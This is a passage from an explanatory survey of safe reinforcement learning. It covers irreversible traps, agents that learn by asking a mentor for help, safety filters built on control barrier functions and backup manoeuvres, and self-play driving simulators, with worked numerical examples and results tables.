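The learner can't tell the two worlds apart until it has acted, and nothing it learns afterwards is of any use. Suppose Heaven pays 1 per step and Hell pays 0, and the learner picks the first action with probability p. On average it loses a share 1 − p of the total reward in the world where that action leads to Heaven, and a share p in the world where it leads to Hell. The two shares add up to 1, so in at least one world the learner loses at least half the total reward on average. That is about 500,000 points over a million steps and 500 million over a billion, so the average loss per step never shrinks. An optimistic algorithm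 such as UCBVI gives both actions the highest possible value, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

Caution does not help either. If the learner has a third action, waiting, that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, then waiting forever loses half the reward it would have received in Heaven. An untried action may lead to Heaven or to disaster, so the learner can justify neither ignoring it nor trying it.

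The example is meant to leave out everything a real driver knows about cliffs. Where mistakes are permanent, the learner has to get some of its knowledge from a source other than its own trials. A designer can supply a policy already known to be safe, or the learner can ask someone who knows the dangers.

### An agent that has to try everything

Low regret requires an agent to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning. A much weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from whatever situation it is in. Cohen and his co-authors prove that even this weaker standard is dangerous.

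Their setting has no list of states. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any random process whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. It may depend on the whole history, and it never restarts. The value V is a weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

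V\*(history up to step t) − V(history up to step t) → 0 as t grows,

where V\* is the best value that any policy could obtain from that history and V is the agent's own.

Both terms start from the agent's own history. If the agent has fallen into a trap where every reward is 0, its value and the best policy's value are both 0, so the difference is 0 and the agent counts as optimal.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as its value does not approach 1. The central step of the proof is a lemma that such an agent must try everything again and again.

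1. Suppose the agent tries some plan nine times in a kind of situation that keeps recurring, and then never again.
2. Imagine a twin environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt, and from then on gives the maximum reward forever. A program can compute the twin, so the agent has to cope with it too.
3. Since the agent never makes the tenth attempt, its experience is the same in both environments.
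4. In the twin, the agent could obtain a value of 1 by carrying out the plan once more. By the No Heaven assumption, the value it actually obtains stays below 1 by some margin. The gap reappears every time the situation recurs, so the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.
5. An agent that meets the standard therefore makes the tenth attempt, and by the same argument the eleventh, and so on without end.

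Cohen and his co-authors call an event accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability ε. The chance that the event has not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a less than 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. Because the number of attempts has no limit, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

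The theorem holds for any event, so it does not depend on a definition of destruction. If the event is the agent's destruction, either something the agent tries destroys it, or the agent ends up with no recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot in that position could do very little.

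A weaker standard, which requires only that the average gap vanish over time, leads to nearly the same conclusion. The three agents that Cohen and colleagues identify as asymptotically optimal in all computable environments try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

### How far the theorem reaches

The twin environment is absurd, so one could object that car designers need not allow for a world in which the tenth drive off a cliff brings permanent bliss. Cohen and his co-authors answer that they deliberately chose such a wide class of environments because the real world is not a finite MDP with visible states. Their result covers any agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. They expect a difficulty confined to finite MDPs to fade as technology improves, as crashes of self-driving cars might, but this one to remain.

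The reply is partly right. If a designer restricts the possibilities to finite MDPs with fixed probabilities, nine failures are evidence about the tenth attempt, and the agent may stop. But the restriction prevents only endless repetition and does not make the first attempt safer, since the Heaven or Hell problem needs just two environments, both finite.

The theorem also gives no time scale for destruction, which could come within a week or after a million years. Any machine with a small constant failure rate will eventually fail as well. The theorem shows that a standard of learning conflicts with survival, but it doesn't predict what will happen to a particular machine.

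A designer can resolve that conflict by giving up the standard. Cohen and colleagues point to AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior belief over all computable environments, and that may at some point stop exploring. They illustrate this with an agent that can choose between two actions. One reliably gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the second action never giving a reward, and it discounts each later step by a further tenth. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, a later attempt has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the action would give a reward of 1 from step 200 onwards.

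Cohen and his co-authors find this behaviour reasonable, but it makes safety depend on the prior. An agent would still jump off a cliff if its prior gave the jump a good chance of leading to paradise.

### Letting someone else explore

The critics propose leaving the dangerous part of exploration to someone who already knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the way parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Roboticists had practical reasons for the same idea. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) proposed an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as an object pushed off a table, and asks for human help only when necessary. A person can put that object back, whereas the critics are concerned with losses that nobody can repair.

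In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or hand the step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. The advisor must be "sane", which means never taking an action that destroys long-run value and taking a long-run optimal action with a probability above some minimum. The agent proceeds like this:

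1. It draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, and for a fixed number of steps follows the policy that would be optimal if the hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take this action here. If one does, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has become too small.

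A sane advisor never enters a trap. If every remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor sometimes takes an action, that action is therefore safe under all of them, and the agent can take it unaided. If the hypothesis the agent is following implies that the advisor takes the action fairly often, but another implies that the advisor never does, delegating to the advisor soon provides evidence against one of the two.

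The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. In a world without traps, choosing at random is sane, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally. But Kosoy's bound on regret, as a share of the maximum, shrinks only with the fourth root of the agent's effective horizon, and it includes a factor of the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000. Even if every other factor is 1, the bound doesn't rule out the maximum regret until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps.

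Mentee, the agent that Cohen and his co-authors propose, has a prior over all computable environments, rather than a finite list, and over the policies its mentor might follow. It usually acts to maximize expected reward under its beliefs. It explores only by deferring to the mentor, and it is more likely to defer when it expects to gain more information by watching. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so the probability that it defers falls to zero. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and may do better.

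Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version in a simulated grid of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and about a fifth were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The mentor was ideal because it knew every trap, so the test mainly confirms that the method works when its main condition holds.

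Mentee's formal guarantee is weaker than it looks. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's, but it may still enter a trap while pursuing reward because it has generalised badly from what it saw. Cohen and his co-authors say they can't guarantee its safety overall. Their theorem also compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from Mentee's current history, so a Mentee in a trap only has to do as well as a mentor put into the same trap. They had criticised the same loophole in asymptotic optimality.

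### Why a few questions are not enough in general

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) seek to minimise the total probability of catastrophe. A small average risk is not good enough, because an agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million steps. The agent's total risk must approach that of a mentor it can ask for help as the run gets longer. The agent never observes the risk itself, because in life one sees whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do in its current situation.

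They first proved that this is impossible in general. If the agent's questions become a vanishing share of its steps, then in the worst case its probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In a numerical example of the construction, a run lasts a million steps and the agent may ask 1,000 questions. Each situation is a random point on a line that the designer of the problem has cut into 20,000 sections. In each section, a coin toss has determined which of two actions carries no risk. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to one in 40,000 in the middle, and averages one in 80,000. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the next. The agent can ask about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the remaining 19,000, so it chooses wrongly about 475,000 times. Each mistake carries little risk, but together they reduce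 its chance of survival to about 0.3 per cent.

Unlike the mentor in this construction, a real driver follows some consistent pattern, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that this can be enough. They assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension. For two actions, it is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. The rules "brake if the gap is below x metres", one for each x, have a VC dimension of 1. No such rule brakes at 20 metres but not at 10, so the class can't produce every combination for even two gaps. The coin-toss mentor requires a class whose VC dimension grows with the length of the run.

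For classes with a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that the situations contain some randomness, so that an adversary can't pick each one exactly. Classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement, don't need this randomness, but the braking rules don't meet that requirement when x can take any value. If either set of conditions holds, a simple algorithm brings both the agent's extra risk and how often it asks questions down to zero as the run gets longer. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell had considered only how to avoid catastrophe, and left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions.

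### Safety and reward together

The 2025 paper answers that question, and Plaut and colleagues published its final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs on its own from the same starting state. If the mentor would have reached Heaven and the agent is in Hell, the agent's regret grows at every step. The setting has no resets and may have infinitely many states.

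An agent that never sees the same state twice has to use what it learned in similar ones. The paper calls the necessary assumption local generalization. In the version for catastrophes it reads

| risk of the mentor's action for s − risk, in s, of the mentor's action for s′ | ≤ L · distance(s, s′),

where s is the present state, s′ an earlier one and L a constant. If a doctor recommended an action for a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, the action is probably about as safe for a spot of 3.1 millimetres. For MDPs, the same inequality limits how far the borrowed action can change the probabilities of the next states.

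Suppose a car's only state variable is the gap to the vehicle ahead, measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is 100 metres. The car drives for a million steps. At each step, the algorithm works as follows.

1. A default learner proposes an action. It keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and picks the action at random in proportion to the weights behind it.
2. The algorithm looks for the nearest earlier gap at which the mentor, asked because of an unfamiliar state, chose this same action. If that gap differs by more than 0.001, or 10 centimetres, the car asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer.
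3. Otherwise the car takes the proposed action.
4. With a probability of about 3 per cent, the algorithm also asks the mentor at random and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.

The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The first takes an ordinary learner that is given the right answer after every step and lets it learn only from randomly chosen steps. With about 32,000 random queries in a million steps, it makes on the order of 1,000,000 / 32,000, or roughly 32, mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second adds the check for unfamiliar states. A mistake can then occur only close to a state where the mentor took the same action, so local generalization limits the loss from each mistake to about 0.001. The total loss from 32 mistakes is about 0.03.

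The third reduction turns this result into a limit on lost reward. The mentor's long-run reward depends on the states it reaches. A mistaken action shifts the probabilities of the agent's next states slightly away from the mentor's, and the second reduction limits the sum of these shifts to 0.03. At any time in the run, the agent is therefore about as likely as the mentor to be in a good state. It loses at most about 0.03 points per step from being in worse states, or about 32,000 points over a million steps.

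For a run of T steps and a state with n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions are at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent is always below 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero as T grows, though the guaranteed rate is slower for larger n.

| Dimensions of the state | Average regret after a million steps, as a share of the maximum | Questions in a million steps | Steps until average regret is 1% |
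|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32,000 | 100 million |
| 4 | 25% | 251,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 53% | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The driving task has four variables. With ten variables, the bound allows the agent to lose more than half the possible reward while asking the mentor at every second step. Restoring just one of the omitted factors, the logarithm of T, raises the 3 per cent in the first row to 44 per cent. Plaut and colleagues call the rate "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

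The slow rate in Plaut's theorem comes from having to cover a high-dimensional space with questions, not from irreversibility. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko proved a bound with the same exponent for infinite MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable. Plaut et al. expect that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

The agent in this theorem never observes a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. The guarantee holds for every reward function because the algorithm uses none. This is an almost complete concession to the critics, since the agent does not learn by trial and error. Unlike Kosoy's agent and Mentee, it also cannot learn how to do better than its mentor.

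### The measure of similarity

The algorithm doesn't require the value of L, but it does require the exact distance from the present state to the nearest relevant one. That distance must also reflect danger. If a spot's risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a scale that places 3 and 3.1 close together violates the assumption. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the spots would place the two far apart. That is true, but someone still has to find that description. They compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations and acknowledge that building one is a major open problem.

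In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh, Plaut and colleagues examined how well existing methods decide when to ask for help. An agent first masters a set of training tasks on its own. It then faces changed tasks alongside an expert it has never worked with, and a learned rule determines at every step which of the two is in control. Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty. The team compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including grid puzzles, video games and a robot arm, and trained and tested more than 2,600 of these rules.

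No method was consistently the best. All of them fell well short of a rule the experimenters optimised directly on the changed tasks with the expert present, an advantage a real agent would not have. Danesh and co-authors attribute the shortfall to the simple kinds of rule the methods consider. The score is average reward minus a penalty for using help, so the experiment does not measure how often agents that failed to ask did permanent damage. The results suggest that current methods are far from the perfect detector in the theorem.

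### The mentor

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. If the mentor's policy leads to crashes, an agent that crashes just as often has no regret in Plaut's sense. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where none exists. Kosoy's advisor may perform poorly but must never enter a trap. Each theorem leaves the hardest part of the safety problem to a person or an existing system. This is sensible for surgery or driving, but much less so for tasks that nobody has yet done safely.

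The mentor also has to be available. In the theory, the mentor always answers before the agent acts, but a step in the driving task lasts half a second, and a human driver who hasn't been watching the road can't take over that quickly. Plaut's mentor also follows one fixed policy throughout and never gets tired or changes its mind.

Cohen and his co-authors would prefer a mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions, if the mentor could be trusted to recognise the danger. They think that in complex environments people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Those people might not see the danger if an agent proposed the sequence, so Mentee lets the mentor choose the action.

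*When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, a 2026 study, tested what happens when the expert is imperfect. The experts were existing controllers for simulated machines, such as a hand-designed gait for a walking robot. The experimenters made them worse in controlled ways, by tuning them badly, biasing their actions or adding noise to their observations. One method chooses at each step between its own action and the expert's, based on its own estimate of their value. It performed worse than a learner with no expert when the expert was already about as good as such a learner could become. Methods that start from the expert's data and take over during training collapsed when the expert was badly tuned in deployment. The study measured performance, not safety, and its experts were not people. But the theorems do not cover a mentor whose quality changes between training and use, and in these tests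 such a change was enough to make some of the methods fail.

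## The view that safety should be enforced outside the learner

Agents that ask for help depend on a mentor who knows the dangers and answers in time. Control engineers instead put a safety filter between the policy and the machine. The filter calculates whether each proposed action would take the system out of a set of states known to be safe, and changes the action if it would. A car with such a filter shouldn't crash even if its policy is half-trained or wrong.

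*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states the strongest form of this position. It requires the probability of a catastrophic failure to be exactly zero. This rules out the constrained MDP, the usual model of safe reinforcement learning, because it only requires the policy to keep an expected cost below a limit. If the limit is one collision per thousand episodes, a car may still collide 2.5 million times in the 2.5 billion episodes of the driving task.

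### Staying inside a set

A filter that only forbids collisions acts too late. A car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second has not collided yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter therefore has to keep the system inside an invariant set of collision-free states. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if every run that starts in the set stays in it forever, and it is controlled invariant if at least one such controller exists.

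A control barrier function, h, describes such a set with a single number, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the version for systems that act in discrete steps. In every state of the set, at least one available action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(state),

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the safety margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step. After k steps at least (1 − α)ᵏ of the original margin remains, so h never becomes negative. With α = 1, the next state only has to be in the set.

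For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is

h = distance − v²/(2a),

where v is the speed and a the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce. The second term is the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, with brakes that manage 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, h is 20. Under full braking the distance and the stopping distance fall by the same amount, so h stays at 20. Full braking therefore satisfies the condition whenever h is not negative, and this makes h a valid barrier function.

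At each step the filter searches the actions that satisfy the condition for the one closest to the policy's proposal. Suppose the policy proposes to hold speed for the next half second. The car would cover 10 metres, and h would fall from 20 to 10. A filter with α = 0.5 accepts this because half the margin remains. With α = 0.1, h must stay at 18 or above, so the filter brakes just hard enough to achieve that, at slightly under 4 m/s².

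If rain halves the car's braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 80 metres, and at 60 metres the true value of h is −20. A filter that still uses the dry figure computes +20. With α = 1, it lets the car hold its speed until the obstacle is 40 metres away and then brakes fully, and the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. The filter's calculation is correct only for a dry road. The designer could assume wet roads all year and accept the longer gap on dry days, or require safety for a whole range of braking strengths, as methods that use uncertainty sets around a model do.

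### Separating safety from learning

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter by two properties. It passes on only actions whose every possible outcome lies in the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failures, and it leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if that action already meets this condition.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment, so if the learner tries to drive into a wall, the car brakes. This filtered environment is an MDP with fixed probabilities, and they prove three things about it. First, training is safe with any learning algorithm. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounted, bounded rewards also converges on this one. Third, if a policy is within ε of the best in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives a policy within ε of the best safe policy. The third result holds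 because the filter makes unsafe actions impossible and leaves every safe action available.

In the driving task, a regret bound combines how long the car takes to learn with how many collisions it has along the way. Enforcing safety outside the learner would separate the two. The car might still need 2.5 billion episodes to learn to drive well, but none of them would contain a collision.

The theorem does not contradict the Heaven or Hell problem, because it assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts inside the safe set. The designer has already supplied the knowledge that the learner in that problem lacks. To build the filter, the designer doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is, but does need to know which outcomes are possible. If a tyre can burst at any speed and a burst tyre can always cause a crash, no state in which the car is moving is safe. A probability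 of exactly zero therefore accounts only for the events that the designer chose to consider.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive to a goal past pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square wall in the other. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action if the robot could still stop in time. With this filter, the robot had no violations in either task over five training runs. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter. Both filtered learners ended with rewards at least as high as those of the standard methods. In the circling task, the first filter also made learning faster, probably because the robot spent less time hitting the wall.

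### A filter for training only

Running a filter on a walking robot is harder because the robot's estimates of its position are noisy and its computing power is limited. Yang's group, including Aaron Ames, who helped develop control barrier functions, therefore uses the filter during training in simulation and then removes it.

Their filter takes little compute because it applies a single linear condition, so an explicit formula gives the safe action closest to the policy's output. For a robot that controls its own velocity, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot's approach speed may not exceed a constant times h. For example, the constant might be 1 per second and the robot half a metre from a pillar. If the policy outputs a velocity of 1 m/s towards the pillar and 1 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. The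 formula is derived for continuous time, but the simulator moves in steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error disappears as the steps become shorter, but at any fixed step length h may still fall slightly below zero.

During training, the policy also receives a penalty whenever it proposes an action that breaks the condition, and the penalty grows with the size of the filter's correction. The researchers trained policies with and without each component on a two-dimensional navigation task, then counted how many of 1,000 random test environments each policy completed.

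| Training | Success with the filter at run time | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one, presumably because it had learned to head straight for the goal and rely on the filter for corrections. Adding the penalty during training largely fixed this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. Without a filter at run time, the policy trained with both was barely better than the one trained with the penalty alone, though the gap widened to about four percentage points when the dynamics included random disturbances. The filter's clearer benefit was during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

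The team then put policies trained with both components on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with no filter and no further training on the hardware. In one trial, the operator's commands would have taken the robot into obstacles, but it changed its velocity to go around them. It found the obstacles with a depth camera and modelled them as cylinders. The robot also climbed stairs without seeing them, relying on sensors in its own body. It managed steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy without the barrier terms. It also climbed concrete stairs outdoors. Yang and colleagues present these trials as trajectories and snapshots, not success rates, so the trials show that the method can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

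Their barrier functions also describe a much simpler system than the robot. The one for obstacles models the body as a disc sliding over the floor, and the one for stairs uses the horizontal distance between the foot and the next riser. Neither accounts for falling over. Once the filter is removed, no theorem covers the robot, and the case for its safety rests on how it performed in tests, as with any other trained policy.

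### Backup manoeuvres

The braking formula was easy to find because only two variables matter for a car on a straight road. In general, computing the largest safe set means solving a version of the Bellman equation over all states. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and 10²⁰ for ten. The practical limit of this method is about six variables, according to Oh and colleagues.

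Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review a method that checks one state at a time instead of computing the whole safe set. The designer chooses a backup policy, such as braking hard, and a small terminal set that is certainly safe, such as standing still off the road. The filter predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to and simulates the backup policy from there. It accepts the action if the simulation reaches the terminal set without a failure on the way.

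The filter can be too cautious, because it allows an action only if the backup manoeuvre would work afterwards, and the policy's own plan may be safe even when the backup isn't. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 45 metres behind a parked lorry and begins a lane change that takes 1.5 seconds. After half a second it will be 35 metres away, too close to stop. Model predictive shielding, a filter that tests the backup only after the next control step, rejects the lane change and brakes. A filter called gatekeeper also tests later moments, and it accepts the lane change because after 1.5 seconds the car will be in a clear lane, where braking is safe again. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. However, the car then spends about a second in which it could not brake safely, and its safety during that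 time depends on the lane change going as predicted.

A better backup policy can also reduce the caution. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the backup policy by reinforcement learning in a two-phase system called PS2-RL.

1. The designers verify a small base set around a steady state, together with a simple controller that keeps the machine there. A learner then practises reaching the base set from elsewhere. It earns a reward only if it arrives without leaving the permitted region, and the reward is higher the sooner it arrives.
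2. A second learner trains for the actual task. The last layer of its neural network is a projection, which replaces the proposed action with the closest one that keeps the backup manoeuvre available. Training signals pass through this layer, so the network learns with the corrections in place.

The learned backup policy doesn't have to be verified in general, because if it performs badly from some state, the simulation shows this and the state doesn't count as safe. Bad training shrinks the safe set but doesn't add unsafe states to it. Yun and colleagues prove that the projection layer's output keeps the system safe under any task policy, provided that the system starts in a state from which the backup works and that the model of the dynamics is exact.

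The test of PS2-RL used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The task was to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling the quadrotor was not allowed to cross. Each method had 10 training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
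| Constrained policy optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL, with its filter kept on | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

The learned backup has less than half the error of the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, it can recover from 69 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 36 per cent for the hand-designed backup, so the drone can safely fly closer to the limit. The comparison with CBF-RL is less informative, because Yun's team had to build a barrier function for it, which could act only through the drone's thrust, not its rotation.

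When the experimenters removed the projection layer after training, no episode was safe. The policy had learned to follow the loop but relied on the layer to enforce the ceiling, much like the policy trained only with a filter in Yang's experiment. When they trained without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger. Oh and colleagues also recommend training with the filter in place, although in their theory the policy needs no information about the filter.

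A method with a safety proof can still break its safety limits when implemented. Model predictive shielding has such a proof, but when it ran as a digital controller that acts at intervals in a lane-keeping test, about 2 per cent of episodes left the permitted strip, by up to 67 centimetres. PS2-RL had no violations in the same test, but it needs an exact deterministic model or a differentiable simulator, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tried it on hardware.

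### Guarantees for unknown dynamics

Where no such model exists, a system can learn one and measure its error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) checks a policy by combining a learned model with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to set error bands for new predictions.

1. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
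2. On 1,000 fresh runs, the experimenters compare predictions with what happened, and choose bands wide enough to contain an entire run 90 per cent of the time.
3. From each of 2,000 new starting points, they predict the run for K steps and check whether the whole band stays within the safe region.
4. They convert the share of starting points that pass into a lower bound on the probability of a safe run.

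The bound is

(share that passed − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − m) · (1 − δ),

where N is the number of starting points, m the 10 per cent of runs that may leave the band, and δ = 0.05 an allowance for an unlucky sample of starting points. Even if all 2,000 pass, this comes to (1 − 0.03) · 0.9 · 0.95, or about 83 per cent. The strongest certificate these settings can give therefore leaves room for roughly one unsafe run in six. Stricter settings would raise the ceiling, but they also widen the bands, so fewer starting points pass.

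The certificate also covers only a short period. On the pole-balancing task CartPole, the method guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. The same certificate does not apply to the next 2.5 seconds because they would begin from different states. In tests over much longer runs, the policies rarely broke the safety limits, which suggests that the true probabilities of staying safe are well above the guaranteed ones.

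The theorem also assumes that the bands hold with 90 per cent probability from every individual starting point. Standard conformal prediction ensures this only on average, so the errors could be concentrated in a few dangerous places. Subtracting 10 percentage points instead of multiplying by 0.9 fixes this, and hardly changes the result when nearly all the starting points pass.

Ma and colleagues tested their method in seven simulated settings, including lane following and drones. In some of the drone tests, two of the competing methods appeared about as safe as Ma's method, but only because the drones had learned to barely move. A safety certificate is easy to obtain for a machine that does nothing, so it is informative only alongside the reward.

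### What lies outside the proof

All these guarantees apply to the state that the filter receives. If a car's sensors report 18 m/s when it is travelling at 20 m/s, the computed stopping distance is 32.4 metres instead of 40. If the filter waits until the last moment to brake, the car hits the obstacle at almost 9 m/s. The designer can add a margin if the maximum error is known, but no margin helps if the camera misses a pedestrian altogether. Ma and colleagues name perfect observation of the state as the most important problem they leave open, and Yun's group leaves limits that depend on perception to future work. Yang's team trains a policy to act safely on noisy observations, which may well be more practical, but the evidence for its safety is test results rather than a proof.

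Many backup schemes also require a safe state that the system can fall back to. Stopping is always safe for the wheeled robot in the tests by Oh and colleagues, but it isn't always safe on a motorway, and an aircraft or a surgeon halfway through an operation can't simply stop.

The last objection is that nobody knows how to write some harms as constraints that a filter can enforce. The tests in these papers involve walls, pillars, ceilings, lane edges and tilt angles, all of which a designer can express as limits on measurable quantities. Some less obvious harms can be expressed the same way. A limit on a patient's total dose of a drug, for example, works once the total dose is part of the state. But nobody has a function h that turns negative when a doctor misses a diagnosis or when a software agent passes on something told to it in confidence. The papers do not address this objection, since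 their theory assumes that someone has already specified the failures. Failures that can be specified this way account for much of the danger from a car or a drone, but hardly any of the danger from a software agent that mostly reads and writes text.

### What sample efficiency still decides

With a perfect filter, faster learning saves time and money but doesn't prevent accidents. Yun and colleagues so describe the 13 hours their quadrotor policy spent in its second phase of training as time spent on performance rather than safety. Oh and colleagues leave to future research the question of how fast a filtered learner reaches the best safe policy.

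Few real filters come entirely from known physics, however, and once part of a filter is learned, the amount of data affects safety again, in a way that depends on which part is learned. In PS2-RL, too little training of the backup policy makes the safe set smaller and the drone more conservative. In the conformal method, a poor model leads to wide error bands, so the policy gets a weaker certificate or none. Methods that enlarge a safe set as data arrive likewise start with tight restrictions and relax them later. In all three cases, inadequate learning reduces performance or weakens or rules out a certificate, provided that the method's assumptions hold. The neural filter that Oh and colleagues tested lacks this protection, and it failed to stop the robot from hitting the wall where its estimate of the safe set was wrong.

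## The view that large-scale training and testing are the practical route

When a neural filter lets a robot hit the wall, engineers usually collect more data, retrain the filter and repeat the test. Many teams develop the whole policy this way, using algorithms without guarantees. They point out that worst-case rates are far from what their algorithms need in practice, and that simulators make it practical to run the many trials an inefficient learner needs. They can measure safety without a theorem by counting crashes per mile, since passengers want to know how often the car crashes.

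### Driving against copies of itself

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy without recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, fills a road network with vehicles that all follow the same policy, so the policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. This method, called self-play, also produced the strongest Go programs. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, so the task gets harder without anyone designing new scenarios.

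Gigaflow varies the reward weights from one vehicle to the next, because copies of the policy with the same reward would all drive alike. The policy receives these weights as an input. The reward may penalize one car heavily for discomfort and another only lightly, which produces a mix of cautious and aggressive drivers.

Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The 2.5 billion episodes of the small driving task would take nearly two thousand years on a real road, but about two days at that speed. The Gigaflow policy trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It beat the previous best results on three independent benchmarks, including tests on recorded traffic with human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

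With a simulator this fast, the number of samples is no longer the main obstacle. But because all the samples come from the simulator, more of them would not correct an error in how it represents roads or people. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a later driving simulator, points out that Gigaflow's training used only synthetic maps.

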